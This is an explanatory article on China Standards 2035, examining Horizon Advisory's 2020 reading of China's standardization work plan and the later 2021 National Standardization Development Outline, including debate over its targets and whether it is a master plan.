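# Nathan Picarsic's reading of China Standards 2035 and the debate over China's 2021 standardization Outline

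## What "China Standards 2035" refers to

China Standards 2035 was a Chinese research project on standardization policy that ran from 2018 to 2020, though many writers also use the name for the national strategy they expected to follow it. In April 2020 Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, co-founders of the consultancy Horizon Advisory, described China Standards 2035 as a coming national plan to set the world's technology standards. In October 2021 Beijing published the National Standardization Development Outline, which was largely about domestic reform, and several analysts argued that Washington had misread both China's plans and the way standards work.

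Horizon Advisory advises companies and governments on China's economic and geopolitical strategy, and its founders work mainly from Chinese-language documents. In May 2020, a few weeks after their report on standards, both became senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute on national security. FDD's press release, *China Experts Emily de La Bruyére And Nate Picarsic Join...* (2020), introduced them as the first Western analysts to document a "China Standards 2035 national plan". De La Bruyère still held her posts at Horizon Advisory and FDD in February 2025, according to *Emily de La Bruyère* (2025), a biography from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. The founders' published biographies cover strategy, supply chains and the military balance, and mention no work inside a standards body.

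Their reading spread quickly. In *Power is 'up for grabs'*, a CNBC report of 26 April that quoted de La Bruyère, Kharpal (2020) told readers to expect a 15-year blueprint before the end of that year. Kharpal wrote that it was widely assumed to be the successor to Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 industrial plan for advanced manufacturing.

### Technical standards and who writes them

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product, process or service should be built or perform. Under the Wi-Fi standard, for example, a laptop from one manufacturer can connect to a router from another because both follow the same published rules for sending data by radio.

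Experts draft such rules in the committees of standards bodies. *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021) describes these committees as mixtures of specialists from industry, government and academia. Standards bodies range from those that cover many fields to those that exist to solve one or two problems. Four matter most in the argument over China. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country, its national standards body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so governments represent their countries there. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G, and companies and research institutes take part in it directly.

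None of these bodies can order anyone to use its standards, so most standards are voluntary. No general law forces a laptop maker to support Wi-Fi, but a laptop without it would sell badly. Governments make some standards compulsory by writing them into regulations, typically where safety is at stake. Usually, though, a standard is adopted because the people who will have to build to it agree on it. In its *Comments on China's Influence in International Standards Setting for Emerging Technologies* (2021), the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, told the US government that participants settle most proposals without a vote.

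Companies can earn money from a standard by owning patents on the technology it requires. Suppose that the Wi-Fi standard prescribes a particular method of encoding a signal, and that one company holds the patent on that method. Every manufacturer that follows the standard then needs a licence from that company. Lawyers call this a standard-essential patent. Standards bodies generally ask the owner to promise licences on fair and reasonable terms, which limits the price, but a small fee on each of several hundred million devices is still a large income. Wei (2021), a researcher at the University of Tokyo, dates the rise of proprietary technology in standards to the 1980s, when information technology grew so complex that some industries had to settle on a common platform before the underlying technology was mature.

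Besides earning royalties, a company whose designs match the standard can bring products to market sooner, while its rivals have to adapt theirs. Later technologies build on the same base, which can produce lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier or country because switching away from its standards costs too much. John Seaman's *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization* (2020), a paper for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, connects this effect with a saying popular in China that ranks companies by what they make, with products at the bottom, technology in the middle and standards at the top.

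### How China makes standards

In China, the state does much of the standard-setting that industry associations do in the United States. Under the planned economy, Chinese standards were compulsory instructions for managing large-scale production. The first Standardization Law, which took effect in 1989, began to allow voluntary standards and more participants, according to the US-China Business Council's *Standards Setting in China* (2020).

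The central agency is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which belongs to the country's market regulator. SAC approves proposals for national standards, numbers the finished standards and notifies the World Trade Organization of the mandatory ones, according to *Recent China's Standardization Development* (2026) by the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), which reports on Chinese standards policy for European industry. SAC also represents China in ISO and IEC, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents it in the ITU. SAC shares control with the ministries, which have their own research institutes and their own standards for the sectors they oversee. Technical committees draft the standards. They draw experts from public bodies and private companies and, as the Dutch institute Clingendael explains, report to the ministry responsible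 for their sector.

National standards are either mandatory or recommended. A mandatory standard binds every producer and seller in its field, and officials can punish those who ignore it. A recommended standard is voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires it. China also has sector standards from ministries, local standards from provinces and cities, enterprise standards that companies write for themselves, and association standards from industry or social organizations.

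Association standards are the main product of the reforms that preceded China Standards 2035. Sheehan and colleagues date the start of those reforms to 2014. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a general reform plan in March 2015 and a five-year plan for standardization at the end of that year. The legislature passed a revised Standardization Law in November 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018. SESEC's *China Standardization as of Sept 2024* (2024) lists the law under 2017, and Clingendael lists it under 2018. The revision gave association standards legal status and ended mandatory sector and local standards, so that only national standards could be mandatory. In March 2020, SAC was still asking officials to fold old mandatory sector and local standards into national ones.

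These changes give industry a bigger role, but Sheehan and colleagues argue that this strengthens a state-centred system rather than showing that the state is withdrawing. They argue that no government has enough engineers of its own to write all the standards of a modern economy, so Beijing has to rely on companies if it wants standards it can use.

The 2015 documents also included international goals. According to the US-China Business Council, China aimed to take part in at least half of all drafting and revision work in recognized international bodies, win more leadership posts in them, and promote Chinese standards through construction contracts and equipment exports. Beijing therefore had a written international standards policy about three years before work began under the name China Standards 2035.

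### The research project, 2018 to 2020

The project formally began on 1 March 2018 with a meeting at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state institution that elects leading engineers as members and advises the government. Sheehan and colleagues say SAC led the project, while the US-China Business Council says the Academy did.

According to SESEC's report on the opening meeting, SAC and the quality-inspection agency to which it then belonged proposed the project and entrusted the research to the Academy. Zhao Xiangeng, a vice-president of the Academy, headed the project group, and Yu Xinli, a vice-administrator of SAC, was the deputy. *CAE Commences Research on China Standards 2035*, a short notice from USITO, an American technology trade office, gives the same division of roles.

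The researchers worked on four subjects:

- the position and goals of a standardization strategy;
- the Chinese standards system, its methods and its evaluation;
- standards to support "high-quality development", the leadership's term for growth through better products instead of greater volume;
- the coordination of military and civilian standards.

SESEC (2019) reported that by December 2019 the team had visited more than 20 provinces, talked to 100 enterprises and drawn on more than 300 experts from research institutions. It had also discussed strategy with foreign standards bodies, including the American, British and German ones, and with ISO and IEC. An outline of the final report already proposed reducing China's five types of standards to two, national and association standards, which ministries and local bureaus strongly resisted.

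The project had no legal force. It produced a research report with suggestions that the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council were free to ignore. The participants submitted their findings in early 2020, according to *China*, a survey by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization. No official final report had appeared by 2021, so outsiders could not compare the findings with what came later.

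Officials also used the name for more than the research. In January 2018, before the project had formally opened, SESEC reported that SAC was preparing a guideline on standardization strategy titled "Chinese Standards 2035". People who had followed the subject from the start therefore had some reason to expect a policy document with that name.

### The 2020 work plan

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) set out 117 tasks for the year in *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), or "Main Points of National Standardization Work in 2020". The document is dated 10 March 2020 and appeared on the government's website two weeks later. SAC addressed it to provincial regulators, central ministries, industry associations and the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, among others. Most of the tasks concern routine administration and sector standards, and some concern work in international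 bodies.

The name China Standards 2035 occurs once in the document, in the first item, where it refers to a project. That item instructs officials to form a drafting group with members from regions and industries, draw fully on the project's results, consult widely, and then write an "Outline of the National Standardization Strategy". The second item supports a further study at the Academy of Engineering, on a national strategy for developing standardization. So in March 2020 SAC wanted the strategy written, but the drafting group had not yet been formed.

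The work plan is an administrative circular for a single year. It sets tasks for officials and places no duties on companies. Its tone is mild even towards officials, whom SAC asks to carry out the tasks in light of their actual conditions. The circular is good evidence of what SAC wanted in 2020 but weaker evidence of what the Party leadership would approve, because SAC ranks below the ministries whose cooperation it needed.

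### The Outline of October 2021

Nineteen months passed between the work plan and the strategy. In March 2021 China adopted its 14th Five-Year Plan. Wei, in *China's National Standardization Development Outline*, counts 58 uses of the word "standards" in the Five-Year Plan. This count somewhat overstates the plan's attention to technical standards, since one of Wei's examples is the goal of a "market system of high standards", which concerns the quality of market rules. In April, SAC announced a standardization development plan and an accompanying action plan in its work plan for 2021.

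The Outline appeared on 10 October 2021, with goals for 2025 and 2035. Its title omitted the word "strategy", which SAC had used the year before. Sources differ slightly on who issued it. *China issues outline to promote standardized national development* (2021), an English report from the state news agency Xinhua, attributes the release to the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council, which handle the two bodies' paperwork. The Chinese title, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names the two bodies themselves, as does Wei. The Chinese title is the better guide to the issuer, and it places the Outline at the highest level of Chinese policymaking.

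The Outline has high rank but is not a statute. The Standardization Law still governs standardization, and the Outline gives direction to the agencies that work under that law. The agencies must turn the Outline's general aims into their own programmes. CSET has also translated one of these programmes, a plan for the national standards system up to 2025 that covers particular technologies in more detail. ORCA's *Shaping Next Generation Technology* notes that action plans followed in July 2022 and July 2024.

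The Outline grew out of the China Standards 2035 project, but it did not include all of the project's work. The US-China Business Council calls the Outline the product of the research that began in 2018, and Wei finds results from all four research groups in the later documents. Coordination of military and civilian standards was one of the project's four subjects and appeared in the 2020 work plan, yet Wei finds no mention of military-civil integration in the Outline. Readers who know only the work plan can therefore misunderstand the policy Beijing adopted.

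### What "the plan" means

Writers on every side of the debate have blurred these differences. In July 2021, three months before the Outline, de La Bruyère, in *China's quest to shape the world through standards setting*, treated China Standards 2035 as a plan that already defined Beijing's goals. Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, thought Washington took Chinese announcements too seriously, but Wilson's *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* also refers to a "forthcoming plan" by that name. *China Standards 2035*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, states that the blueprint was published at the end of 2020, when Beijing had published nothing of the kind. Clingendael was still using the name for a whole strategy in 2025.

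The loose usage is often harmless, but it matters when someone infers China's intentions from the text of "the plan". The project's findings were advice, the work plan was one agency's agenda for a year, and only the Outline carried the authority of the Party leadership. In April 2020 the Outline did not exist and the findings were unpublished, so Picarsic and de La Bruyère could read only the work plan. Assessing any claim about "the plan", whether by them or by a critic, therefore first requires establishing whether it concerns the project, the work plan or the Outline.

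## How Picarsic and de La Bruyère read the plan

In April 2020, Horizon Advisory published *China Standards 2035: Beijing's Platform Geopolitics and "Standardization Work in 2020"*. "Standardization Work in 2020" is that year's work plan, a list of 117 tasks that SAC had issued in March. "Platform geopolitics" is a theory about how states now compete for power. Picarsic and de La Bruyère used the theory to interpret the list and concluded that Beijing was preparing a national strategy to set the world's technology standards.

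FDD's staff biography *Nathan Picarsic* repeats the claim that Picarsic's work was the first Western analysis of the plan. This is generous, since SESEC had noted the coming guideline in January 2018. On 27 March 2020 SESEC (2020) also summarized the new work plan in English, in the flat tone of the original. What Horizon added was an interpretation, which depends on five premises:

- Beijing treats technical standards as a source of national power.
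- China Standards 2035 is the successor to Made in China 2025.
- The 2020 work plan shows what the final plan will contain.
- The Chinese state can steer Chinese companies and, through them, standards bodies.
- Once other countries have adopted a standard, whoever controls it has lasting leverage over them.

The other premises can still hold if the work plan turns out to be a poor guide to the final plan. They would then support a general worry about Chinese standards policy, but not a prediction about a particular document.

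Both founders signed the report. De La Bruyère also explained the thinking behind it under her own name, to CNBC in April 2020 and in an article for the Hinrich Foundation in July 2021. Some of her wording there is sharp, and it would be unfair to attribute it to Picarsic, who did not sign it.

### Platform geopolitics

Platform geopolitics means competition between states for control of the systems through which other people trade and communicate. *The New Metrics for Building Geopolitical Power in a New World*, a spring 2020 essay in the National Interest that is probably by de La Bruyère, gives a full account of the idea. The author argues that states used to gain resources mainly by conflict, so analysts could measure power by counting aircraft carriers or comparing economic output. Resources now move mainly by exchange, and a state that controls the means of exchange has power over everyone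 who needs them.

The essay divides those means into networks, standards and platforms. Networks, such as telephone systems, pipelines and financial markets, connect the parties. Standards are the rules for exchange on a network. Platforms are the places where exchange happens, such as Alipay, Facebook or the New York Stock Exchange.

The author's model is Amazon. A furniture maker who wants to reach American customers has to sell through Amazon, however good the furniture is. Amazon records every sale, so it can spot a chair that sells well, offer a cheaper copy and rank the copy higher in search results. The maker loses sales but cannot leave, because the customers are on Amazon. Sellers' inventions thus strengthen the company that competes with them. A government in Amazon's position could take a share of transactions, favour its own companies, collect the data and threaten to cut an opponent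 off. The author thinks China is well placed for such a contest because its size helps it attract users, who prefer the largest network, and because Beijing can plan centrally while its competitors are divided and seek short-term profit.

The theory uses the word "standards" much more broadly than engineers do. Its examples include currencies and World Trade Organization rules as well as rail gauges and 5G, and an argument about the power of the dollar does not automatically apply to a specification for car chargers. The comparison with Amazon has a similar weakness. Amazon owns its website and can change the rules whenever it likes. A company whose method becomes part of an ISO standard may earn royalties and get a head start, but it does not own the standard or learn anything about the customers of the other companies that use it. The comparison works better for a company that builds or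 runs a network. The essay's main example is 5G, where the author complains that subsidized Chinese suppliers are winning the world market. Some of the leverage that the theory attributes to standards therefore comes from selling equipment.

### The general premises

Of the five premises, the one about power has the best support. De La Bruyère quoted a 2015 article in the Zhejiang Daily that concluded that "the one who obtains the standards gains the world". A provincial newspaper does not make national policy, but Ray Bowen cited better evidence in his testimony for a March 2020 hearing of the USCC. He pointed to speeches from 2014 to 2016, attributed to the Party leader Xi Jinping, that called standards the "first chess move" of global expansion. Bowen prepared this testimony before Horizon published its report, so the premise was already circulating among China specialists in Washington.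 Beijing may well value standards both as a source of power and for more domestic reasons. In the introduction to the work plan, SAC wrote that standards have a foundational and strategic role in modernizing the way the state governs.

The link with Made in China 2025 is looser. In the National Interest essay, China Standards is both "the successor to, and the strategic force behind" the older plan, and it grows out of a national standards strategy that China launched on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001. If this history is right, standards policy is about fourteen years older than Made in China 2025, so "successor" is an odd word for it. The work plan does not mention Made in China 2025, but twelve of its tasks cover advanced manufacturing, including smart factories, ships, railway equipment and electric cars. The two policies therefore share a subject, though this does not show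 that one was meant to replace the other.

De La Bruyère made the clearest statements about the state's ability to steer companies and standards bodies. In her view, Beijing promotes a system that strengthens Chinese companies, rather than a neutral one in which negotiators look for ways to make technologies work together, and China's size and centralization will spread the effects worldwide. She also named the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among Asia-Pacific countries, and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, as channels outside the standards bodies. The National Interest essay contains the stronger claim that China is "co-opting" the standards bodies themselves.

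The work plan supports a milder version of Picarsic and de La Bruyère's reading. SAC wanted more Chinese proposals, new technical committees, and more Chinese committee heads and secretariats. It also planned performance reviews for the Chinese organizations that deal with international bodies. The plan contained no instructions on how Chinese experts should vote. This is good evidence that Beijing wanted influence, but whether more proposals and chairs would bring control depends on how the international bodies make decisions.

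The premise about lasting leverage combines a claim about income with a claim about coercion, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. Thompson and Montgomery (2021), in *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies*, cite the first page of the Horizon report for the point that standards endure and patents run for decades, so companies can collect income for decades too. Their own example is Qualcomm, an American company that earned more than a fifth of its 2018 revenue from licensing patents. The claim about coercion, from the National Interest essay, is that whoever sets the rules of exchange can easily coerce an opponent. But coercion requires the ability to refuse access, and a patent owner who has promised a standards body to license on fair terms has given up much of that ability.

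### The work plan as a forecast

Horizon bases its specific predictions on the work plan, and some of the tasks support its reading. Task 1, the order to draft the Outline, shows that SAC had announced a strategy. Task 80 is to speed up work on turning standards in which China has a technical advantage into international ones. The fields named are new energy, new materials, quantum computing, digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical object), smart manufacturing and construction.

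Five tasks join military and civilian standards. SAC wanted more standards that both sides could use, common codes for goods and equipment, clearer procedures for drafting joint standards, more jointly run committees and shared access to information. It sent the list to the Party office for military-civil fusion, the policy of pooling military and civilian resources. Picarsic and de La Bruyère therefore had grounds to treat standards as a security matter.

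The rest of the list looks different. It has five chapters:

| Chapter | Tasks | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | 1–6 | 6 | Drafting the Outline |
| Reform of the Chinese system | 7–32 | 26 | Fewer recommended standards, better association standards |
| Standards by field | 33–77 | 45 | Epidemic control, farming, rural toilets, elder care, 5G |
| International work | 78–89 | 12 | Proposals to ISO and IEC, adoption of international standards |
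| Management and services | 90–117 | 28 | Faster drafting, university courses |

The international chapter has twelve tasks, about a tenth of the list. Four concern bringing international standards into China rather than exporting Chinese ones. Four cover cooperation and translation, including closer bilateral work with the United States. The other four, tasks 78 to 81, concern China's influence in international bodies.

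5G, artificial intelligence and blockchain, the technologies that worried Washington most, appear in another chapter, under task 55, where SAC wanted systems of standards for them and published guidance. Task 80 names none of the three, although the Chinese wording leaves its list of fields open. The work plan contains no campaign for international 5G standards.

This count is limited because it gives rural toilets the same weight as quantum computing, when a single task can matter more than a hundred others. The number of tasks also partly reflects how many ministries and sectors SAC has to serve. Counting by chapter heading misses at least ten tasks elsewhere in the list that involve other countries, such as taking association standards abroad and teaching standardization with Belt and Road countries. Adding them brings the international total to 22 tasks, just under a fifth of the list.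 A standard written for the Chinese market can also become an international proposal later.

The count shows how SAC meant to divide its attention in 2020, so the work plan was not mainly a programme for setting the world's standards. We cannot tell from the count how ambitious task 80 was or how much funding it had.

Task 1 itself raises a bigger difficulty for the forecast. SAC told the drafters to draw on the research project and wide consultation. It did not tell them to build the strategy from the other 116 tasks, which were SAC's own agenda for one year. Predicting the strategy from this agenda requires assuming that the Party leadership would want in 2035 roughly what SAC wanted in 2020. That was a fair assumption for broad aims, because China's international goals had been stable since 2015, but it was much riskier for details and emphasis. For example, military-civil integration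 had five tasks in the work plan, but Wei found no mention of it in the Outline.

De La Bruyère was still reading planning documents this way in July 2021. Her list of fields in which Beijing hoped to shape international standards included new energy, quantum computing, smart manufacturing and new materials, which are all in task 80. It also included electric vehicle charging, which the work plan covers only under Chinese standards, and farm production in Central Asia and Southeast Asia, which is not in the work plan. By then she was evidently using other documents as well.

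### The uptake in Washington

The work plan seems to have attracted more notice abroad than in China. A Chinese commentator, translated into English in Finadium's *China Standards 2035 are the "real key" to Sino-US tech competition*, recalled that Chinese media had barely reported it, while foreigners paid it close attention. The commentator also took the plan as a sign that "China Standard 2035" was about to appear, so Americans were not the only ones who expected it.

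Concern in Washington about Chinese standards predated the Horizon report. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an American commission on cybersecurity, called for the United States to participate more actively in standards forums. That same month the USCC held the hearing for which Bowen testified. Later in 2020 the USCC concluded in *The China Model* that Beijing used standards as a policy tool, and it recommended hearings on a new committee to coordinate American standards policy. It listed its sources as the March hearing, an April roundtable, open-source research and outside experts. That research may have included Horizon's work, but the USCC did not say so in describing its sources.

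De La Bruyère did have access to officials in Washington. The commission heard her on 8 May 2020, a few weeks after the report came out, but her subject was *China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (2020). She was not among the four witnesses at a Senate hearing on economic competition with China that December. Representative Will Hurd opened with the older plan, according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *U.S.-China* (2021): "We all know about Made In China 2025." In March 2022 the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, published *Ambitions numériques de la Chine*, a report that she edited with two colleagues, and thanked the State Department for supporting the project. In February 2025 she testified to the commission on technology competition, according to its *February 6 2025 Hearing Transcript*. The invitations and funding show that officials took her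 work seriously, but not that the 2020 report changed a policy.

Thompson and Montgomery used Horizon's report in a June 2021 paper for the Day One Project, which publishes policy proposals on science and technology. Besides the point about patents, they cite it for the statement that China works to shape standards to its advantage. They cite a newspaper report and another analyst's article for the more specific accusations that Beijing rewards companies for proposing standards and forces them to vote as a bloc. Horizon's report has a supporting role in the paper, whose recommendations they present as an extension of the Solarium Commission's proposal and of a provision in the defence authorization act for 2021.

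Thomas and Schwarber reported for the American Institute of Physics that in March 2022 the House Science Committee looked for ways to strengthen the American position in standards-setting while leaving industry in charge of negotiations.

The name China Standards 2035 nevertheless remained in use. On 10 May 2023 Laurie Locascio, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, appeared before the same committee. Representative Bill Posey asked her whether China was co-opting standards bodies, an exchange MeriTalk also reported. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America (2023), an advocacy group, she answered that China had "laid down the gauntlet" with a China Standards 2035 strategy, in which it declared that it meant to be "the global gold standard". Beijing had published no strategy under that name, and the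 work plan contains no such phrase. By then the Outline had been public for nineteen months. Locascio did not mention Horizon, and she could have picked up the name from any of the many people using it.

She also drew a different conclusion from de La Bruyère's. She told the committee that the United States still held more leadership positions than China, and that China would not be building trade barriers as long as it took part in international bodies. She warned that China might withdraw and rely on its own standards, which would split the world in two. Posey also asked whether NIST tracks which Chinese standards other countries adopt. Locascio replied that the government does not, so it was not collecting the data needed to test the claim about lasting leverage.

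## What the Outline says and whether it is a master plan

The Outline is short for its scope, with nine chapters, 35 numbered sections and about 8,000 Chinese characters. The first chapter sets the goals. The next seven deal with science and technology, industry, the environment, urban and rural life, opening to the world, reform of the Chinese system, and the institutes and staff that standards work needs. The last chapter covers implementation. SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021) is a full English translation.

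Town and country life takes up six sections, more than any other subject. Their topics include rural toilets, home-stay tourism, funerals, counter-terrorism and fitness coaching.

The leadership set four shifts for 2025:

- Government and market would supply standards in equal measure, where government had led before.
- Standards would serve the whole economy and society instead of mainly industry and trade.
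- Domestic and international work would drive each other, where domestic needs had driven the work before.
- Quality and benefits would matter more than number and scale.

The goal for 2035 is a system that is "market-driven and government-guided", in CSET's translation. SESEC translates the second term as "government-led", which would mean that China was to move away from a government-led system by 2025 and back to one by 2035. "Guided" makes more sense, and it fits a later section on international work, where the government guides and companies take the lead.

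### Emerging technologies and work abroad

In one sentence, the Outline calls for research on standards for artificial intelligence, quantum information and biotechnology. It tells officials to develop technology, standards and industry together in blockchain, big data, new energy and several other fields. It also calls for "key technical standards" for high-speed trains, electric cars and robots, and safety standards for driverless vehicles. The Outline's section on these technologies does not mention foreign markets or international bodies. The Outline never names 5G, which appears only in a translator's footnote about "new infrastructure".

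The Outline devotes a three-section chapter to international work. The Belt and Road Initiative takes up part of one sentence, on promoting standards cooperation among the countries along it. The same section covers dialogue with the BRICS countries and APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum, and joint work on international standards for climate change, clean water, green finance and digital matters. The chapter also calls for more translations of Chinese standards, more mutual recognition with other countries and more adoption of international standards in China. It calls for specialized international standards bodies to set up in China, and for foreign-owned companies there to take part in drafting standards.

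Sheehan and colleagues write that the Outline names ISO as a key venue. The full translation refers only to "international standard organizations", but the slip matters little because ISO is one of them.

### The targets for 2025

Four of the goals for 2025 have numbers attached:

| Target for 2025 | Latest official figure known |
|---|---|
| More than 50% of key-technology and applied science projects produce research on standards | None |
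| A national standard takes less than 18 months on average | 24 months (2020) |
| Conversion rate of international standards above 85% | 88.9% (end of 2025) |
| More than 50 innovation bases | 47 (end of 2020) |

The 88.9% figure comes from a February 2026 briefing by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), reported in China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). The 2020 figures come from the annual report of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which belongs to SAMR.

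Innovation bases are centres that help turn research into standards. The one for solar power runs a test laboratory, and its data persuaded foreign experts to include a Chinese method for testing double-sided panels in an IEC document. China had 47 bases at the end of 2020 and needed four more to meet the target. The 50% target is harder to judge. The first action plan for the Outline ordered ministries to compile statistics on it, according to NEDO's *16部門が「国家標準化発展綱要」の貫徹実行について文書を印刷配布*, a translation by a Japanese technology agency, so quite possibly nobody was measuring it when the leadership chose the number.

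SESEC's April 2026 review, *China Standardization*, concludes that China met most of its 2025 targets because officials had performance indicators to satisfy. It attributes the missed targets to difficulties inside government or to the targets being unrealistic, but does not list which targets fall into each group.

### What the 85% measures

The conversion rate has caused the most confusion. In the CSET translation, the "conversion rate of international standards" is to exceed 85%, which most naturally means that China will adopt international standards at home. Sheehan and colleagues instead describe a target to align 85% of China's domestic standards with international ones. JETRO's *「国家標準化発展綱要」（いわゆる「中国標準 2035」）が公表* (2021), from the Japanese trade agency's Hong Kong office, gives much the same reading. *New plan to bolster China's standard-setting ability in crucial technologies* (2021),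 in the Party-owned Global Times, reverses the direction and reports that 85% of national standards were to become international ones.

SAMR's *采用国际标准管理办法* (2025), the regulation on adopting international standards, comes closest to officially defining "conversion". It defines adoption as converting the content of an ISO, IEC or ITU standard, unchanged or modified, into a Chinese national standard. Conversion therefore means turning international standards into Chinese ones, and Global Times reversed the direction.

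The Outline's 85% is a conversion rate, which Gong and Zhang, in *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a background paper for the World Bank, define as the number of international standards converted into Chinese ones divided by the number judged suitable for China. This is their wording and not SAC's, but it fits the regulation. It also fits the Outline, which applies the 85% only to conversion and sets no number for its goal of greater consistency between Chinese and international standards. Pu Chun, a deputy head of SAMR, also treated the two rates as separate figures when giving China Daily a consistency rate of 96.15% for major consumer goods.

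China had 39,847 national standards at the end of 2020, and that figure is enough to show how much the readings differ. Calculating the official measure also requires the number of international standards judged suitable for China, for which an invented figure of 20,000 is used here.

| Reading of the target | Calculation | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt international standards in China | 85% of 20,000 (invented) | Convert 17,000 international standards |
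| Align Chinese standards with international ones | 85% of 39,847 | Align about 33,870 Chinese standards |
| Turn Chinese standards into international ones | 85% of 39,847 | Get about 33,870 Chinese standards accepted abroad |

If each of the 17,000 became one Chinese standard, they would make up about 43% of the 39,847. China could then meet its target even if the other 22,847 were entirely home-grown. On the alignment reading, no more than about 5,980 Chinese standards could differ from international practice. The Global Times version is impossible on any practical timetable, because China led the development of 285 international standards in 2025 and would need about 119 years at that pace to reach 33,870.

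Even the official measure is flexible. Officials decide which international standards are suitable, so they can raise the rate by shortening the list. A modified version counts if it keeps most of the content and the key provisions, according to SESEC's *Translation of Understand China's Administrative Measures for the Adoption of International Standards* (2025). An ISO standard that Chinese experts wrote also counts once China converts it. Sheehan and colleagues had the wrong measure, but their advice to put little weight on the exact number still holds, because the definitions are easy to manipulate. Li Aixian, a former vice-president of China's national standards institute, has given an "adoption rate" above 94%, without explaining how it relates to the regulator's 88.9%.

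The broad direction is clearer than the percentage. China adopted 1,510 international standards in 2025, more than five for each one it led.

### Four meanings of "master plan"

People who call the Outline a master plan, or deny that it is one, can mean four different things by the term: that the Outline has the authority of the top leadership, continues the China Standards 2035 project, is aimed mainly abroad, or sets binding and specific steps.

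The Outline is clearly authoritative. The Central Committee and the State Council told every region and department to implement it conscientiously, "in light of actual conditions", in the notice accompanying Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家标准化发展纲要》*. The final chapter places standardization under the Party's overall leadership. Provinces must include standardization when they evaluate officials' performance, and major issues go to the Central Committee for instructions.

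The Outline only partly continues the China Standards 2035 project. JETRO calls it the "so-called China Standards 2035" and traces it through SAC's announcement of January 2018 and the 2020 work plan. The Outline also shows a trace of the Academy of Engineering's later work. More than 340 experts took part in a 2020 study there that recommended, among other things, numerical indicators for turning research into standards. The Outline's 50% target is one such indicator.

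However, the Outline keeps all five types of standard, rejecting the project's boldest proposal, which was to cut them to two. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, report that the project's recommendations led to intense infighting in the bureaucracy and "were never fully adopted". Many of the project's ideas did get through, including the larger role for industry. But anyone who treats the project and the Outline as one plan misses that SAC lost the argument over cutting the types of standard.

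The claim that the Outline aims mainly abroad is the weakest of the four. Only three of the Outline's 35 sections are in its international chapter. Counting sections is crude, for the same reasons as counting tasks in the work plan, but the numerical targets also suggest a domestic focus. The only international one is for bringing standards into China. The leadership set no numerical targets for committee posts, proposals or Chinese standards used abroad, although the 2015 plans included one for China's share of international drafting.

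Much of the text concerns a different goal, improving Chinese industry. One section on manufacturing calls for some standards to stay "moderately ahead of the average level of industrial development". Sheehan and colleagues explain that setting standards high is meant to force manufacturers to upgrade. They also warn that a standard set too early can tie Chinese companies to a technology that soon goes out of date.

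A focus "mainly at home" still allows for considerable ambition abroad. One of the four shifts gives international work the same weight as domestic work, and SESEC expected in 2021 that the two would receive equal resources. Gong and Zhang, who have no stake in the Washington debate, think the Outline shows a strategic aim of leadership in global technology standards. They cite the passage on AI and quantum information, which is poor evidence because it concerns research. The sections on cooperation and internationalization would have been better evidence.

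The Outline contains few binding or specific steps. Its typical verbs are "promote", "improve" and "strengthen". It has no budget or penalties, and it rarely assigns a task to a particular ministry. Later action plans supplied the detail. Sixteen departments issued the first in 2022, with 33 actions and a list of the bodies responsible for each group of tasks. In March 2024, SAMR and 17 other bodies issued the second, *贯彻实施〈国家标准化发展纲要〉行动计划（2024—2025年）*, which covers integrated circuits, AI, connected cars and 6G, and names lead ministries.

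The government dropped even some of the Outline's explicit instructions. The Outline called for a "Top Runner" scheme, which ranks companies by the quality of their own standards, and for a programme to recognize companies that innovate through standards. SESEC reports that the government cancelled the Top Runner scheme in December 2025 and the recognition programme in March 2026, along with the assessment of innovation bases. Ministries also continued to compete with each other. In 2026 the industry ministry set up 13 technical committees of its own, including one on AI, although SAC already had one. The Outline had therefore not settled who was in charge of AI standards, as a master plan in the strict sense would have done.

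### Carnegie's case and the reply

Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson published an article with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, less than three weeks after the Outline appeared. They described the Outline as an attempt to guide a "sprawling bureaucracy" and as a nudge towards a greater role for industry. They thought much of it required no response from other countries. Their article does not mention Horizon Advisory. In their 2023 article, Sheehan and Feldgoise respond to what they call Washington's "master narrative", which they attribute to the foreign-policy establishment in general.

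The cancelled schemes and competing committees support the description of the Outline as guidance to a bureaucracy. The evidence on industry is more mixed. Association standards rose from 21,350 at the end of 2020 to more than 122,000 by early 2026, but they were already growing fast before the Outline, so it does not account for all of the increase. Many of the new standards were also of little use. Chinese organizations published more than 400 for drones alone, and the authorities have since abolished nearly 2,000 "zombie standards" that nobody applied. In a survey of 1,533 listed specialist companies, over half had never taken part in writing a national standard.

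Sheehan and colleagues at Carnegie conceded that more industry involvement strengthens the state-centred system. SESEC's review supports this point, finding that the state remains dominant and that government bodies control even some association standards. Sheehan and colleagues also expected the Outline to set off a surge of activity, as officials tried to prove themselves and companies looked for subsidies. The new prizes and payments could encourage the collusion and pressure that critics had accused Chinese participants of, and Beijing might gain more influence over standards of every kind. They also warned that other countries could see the push for alignment as preparation for imposing Chinese standards on them.

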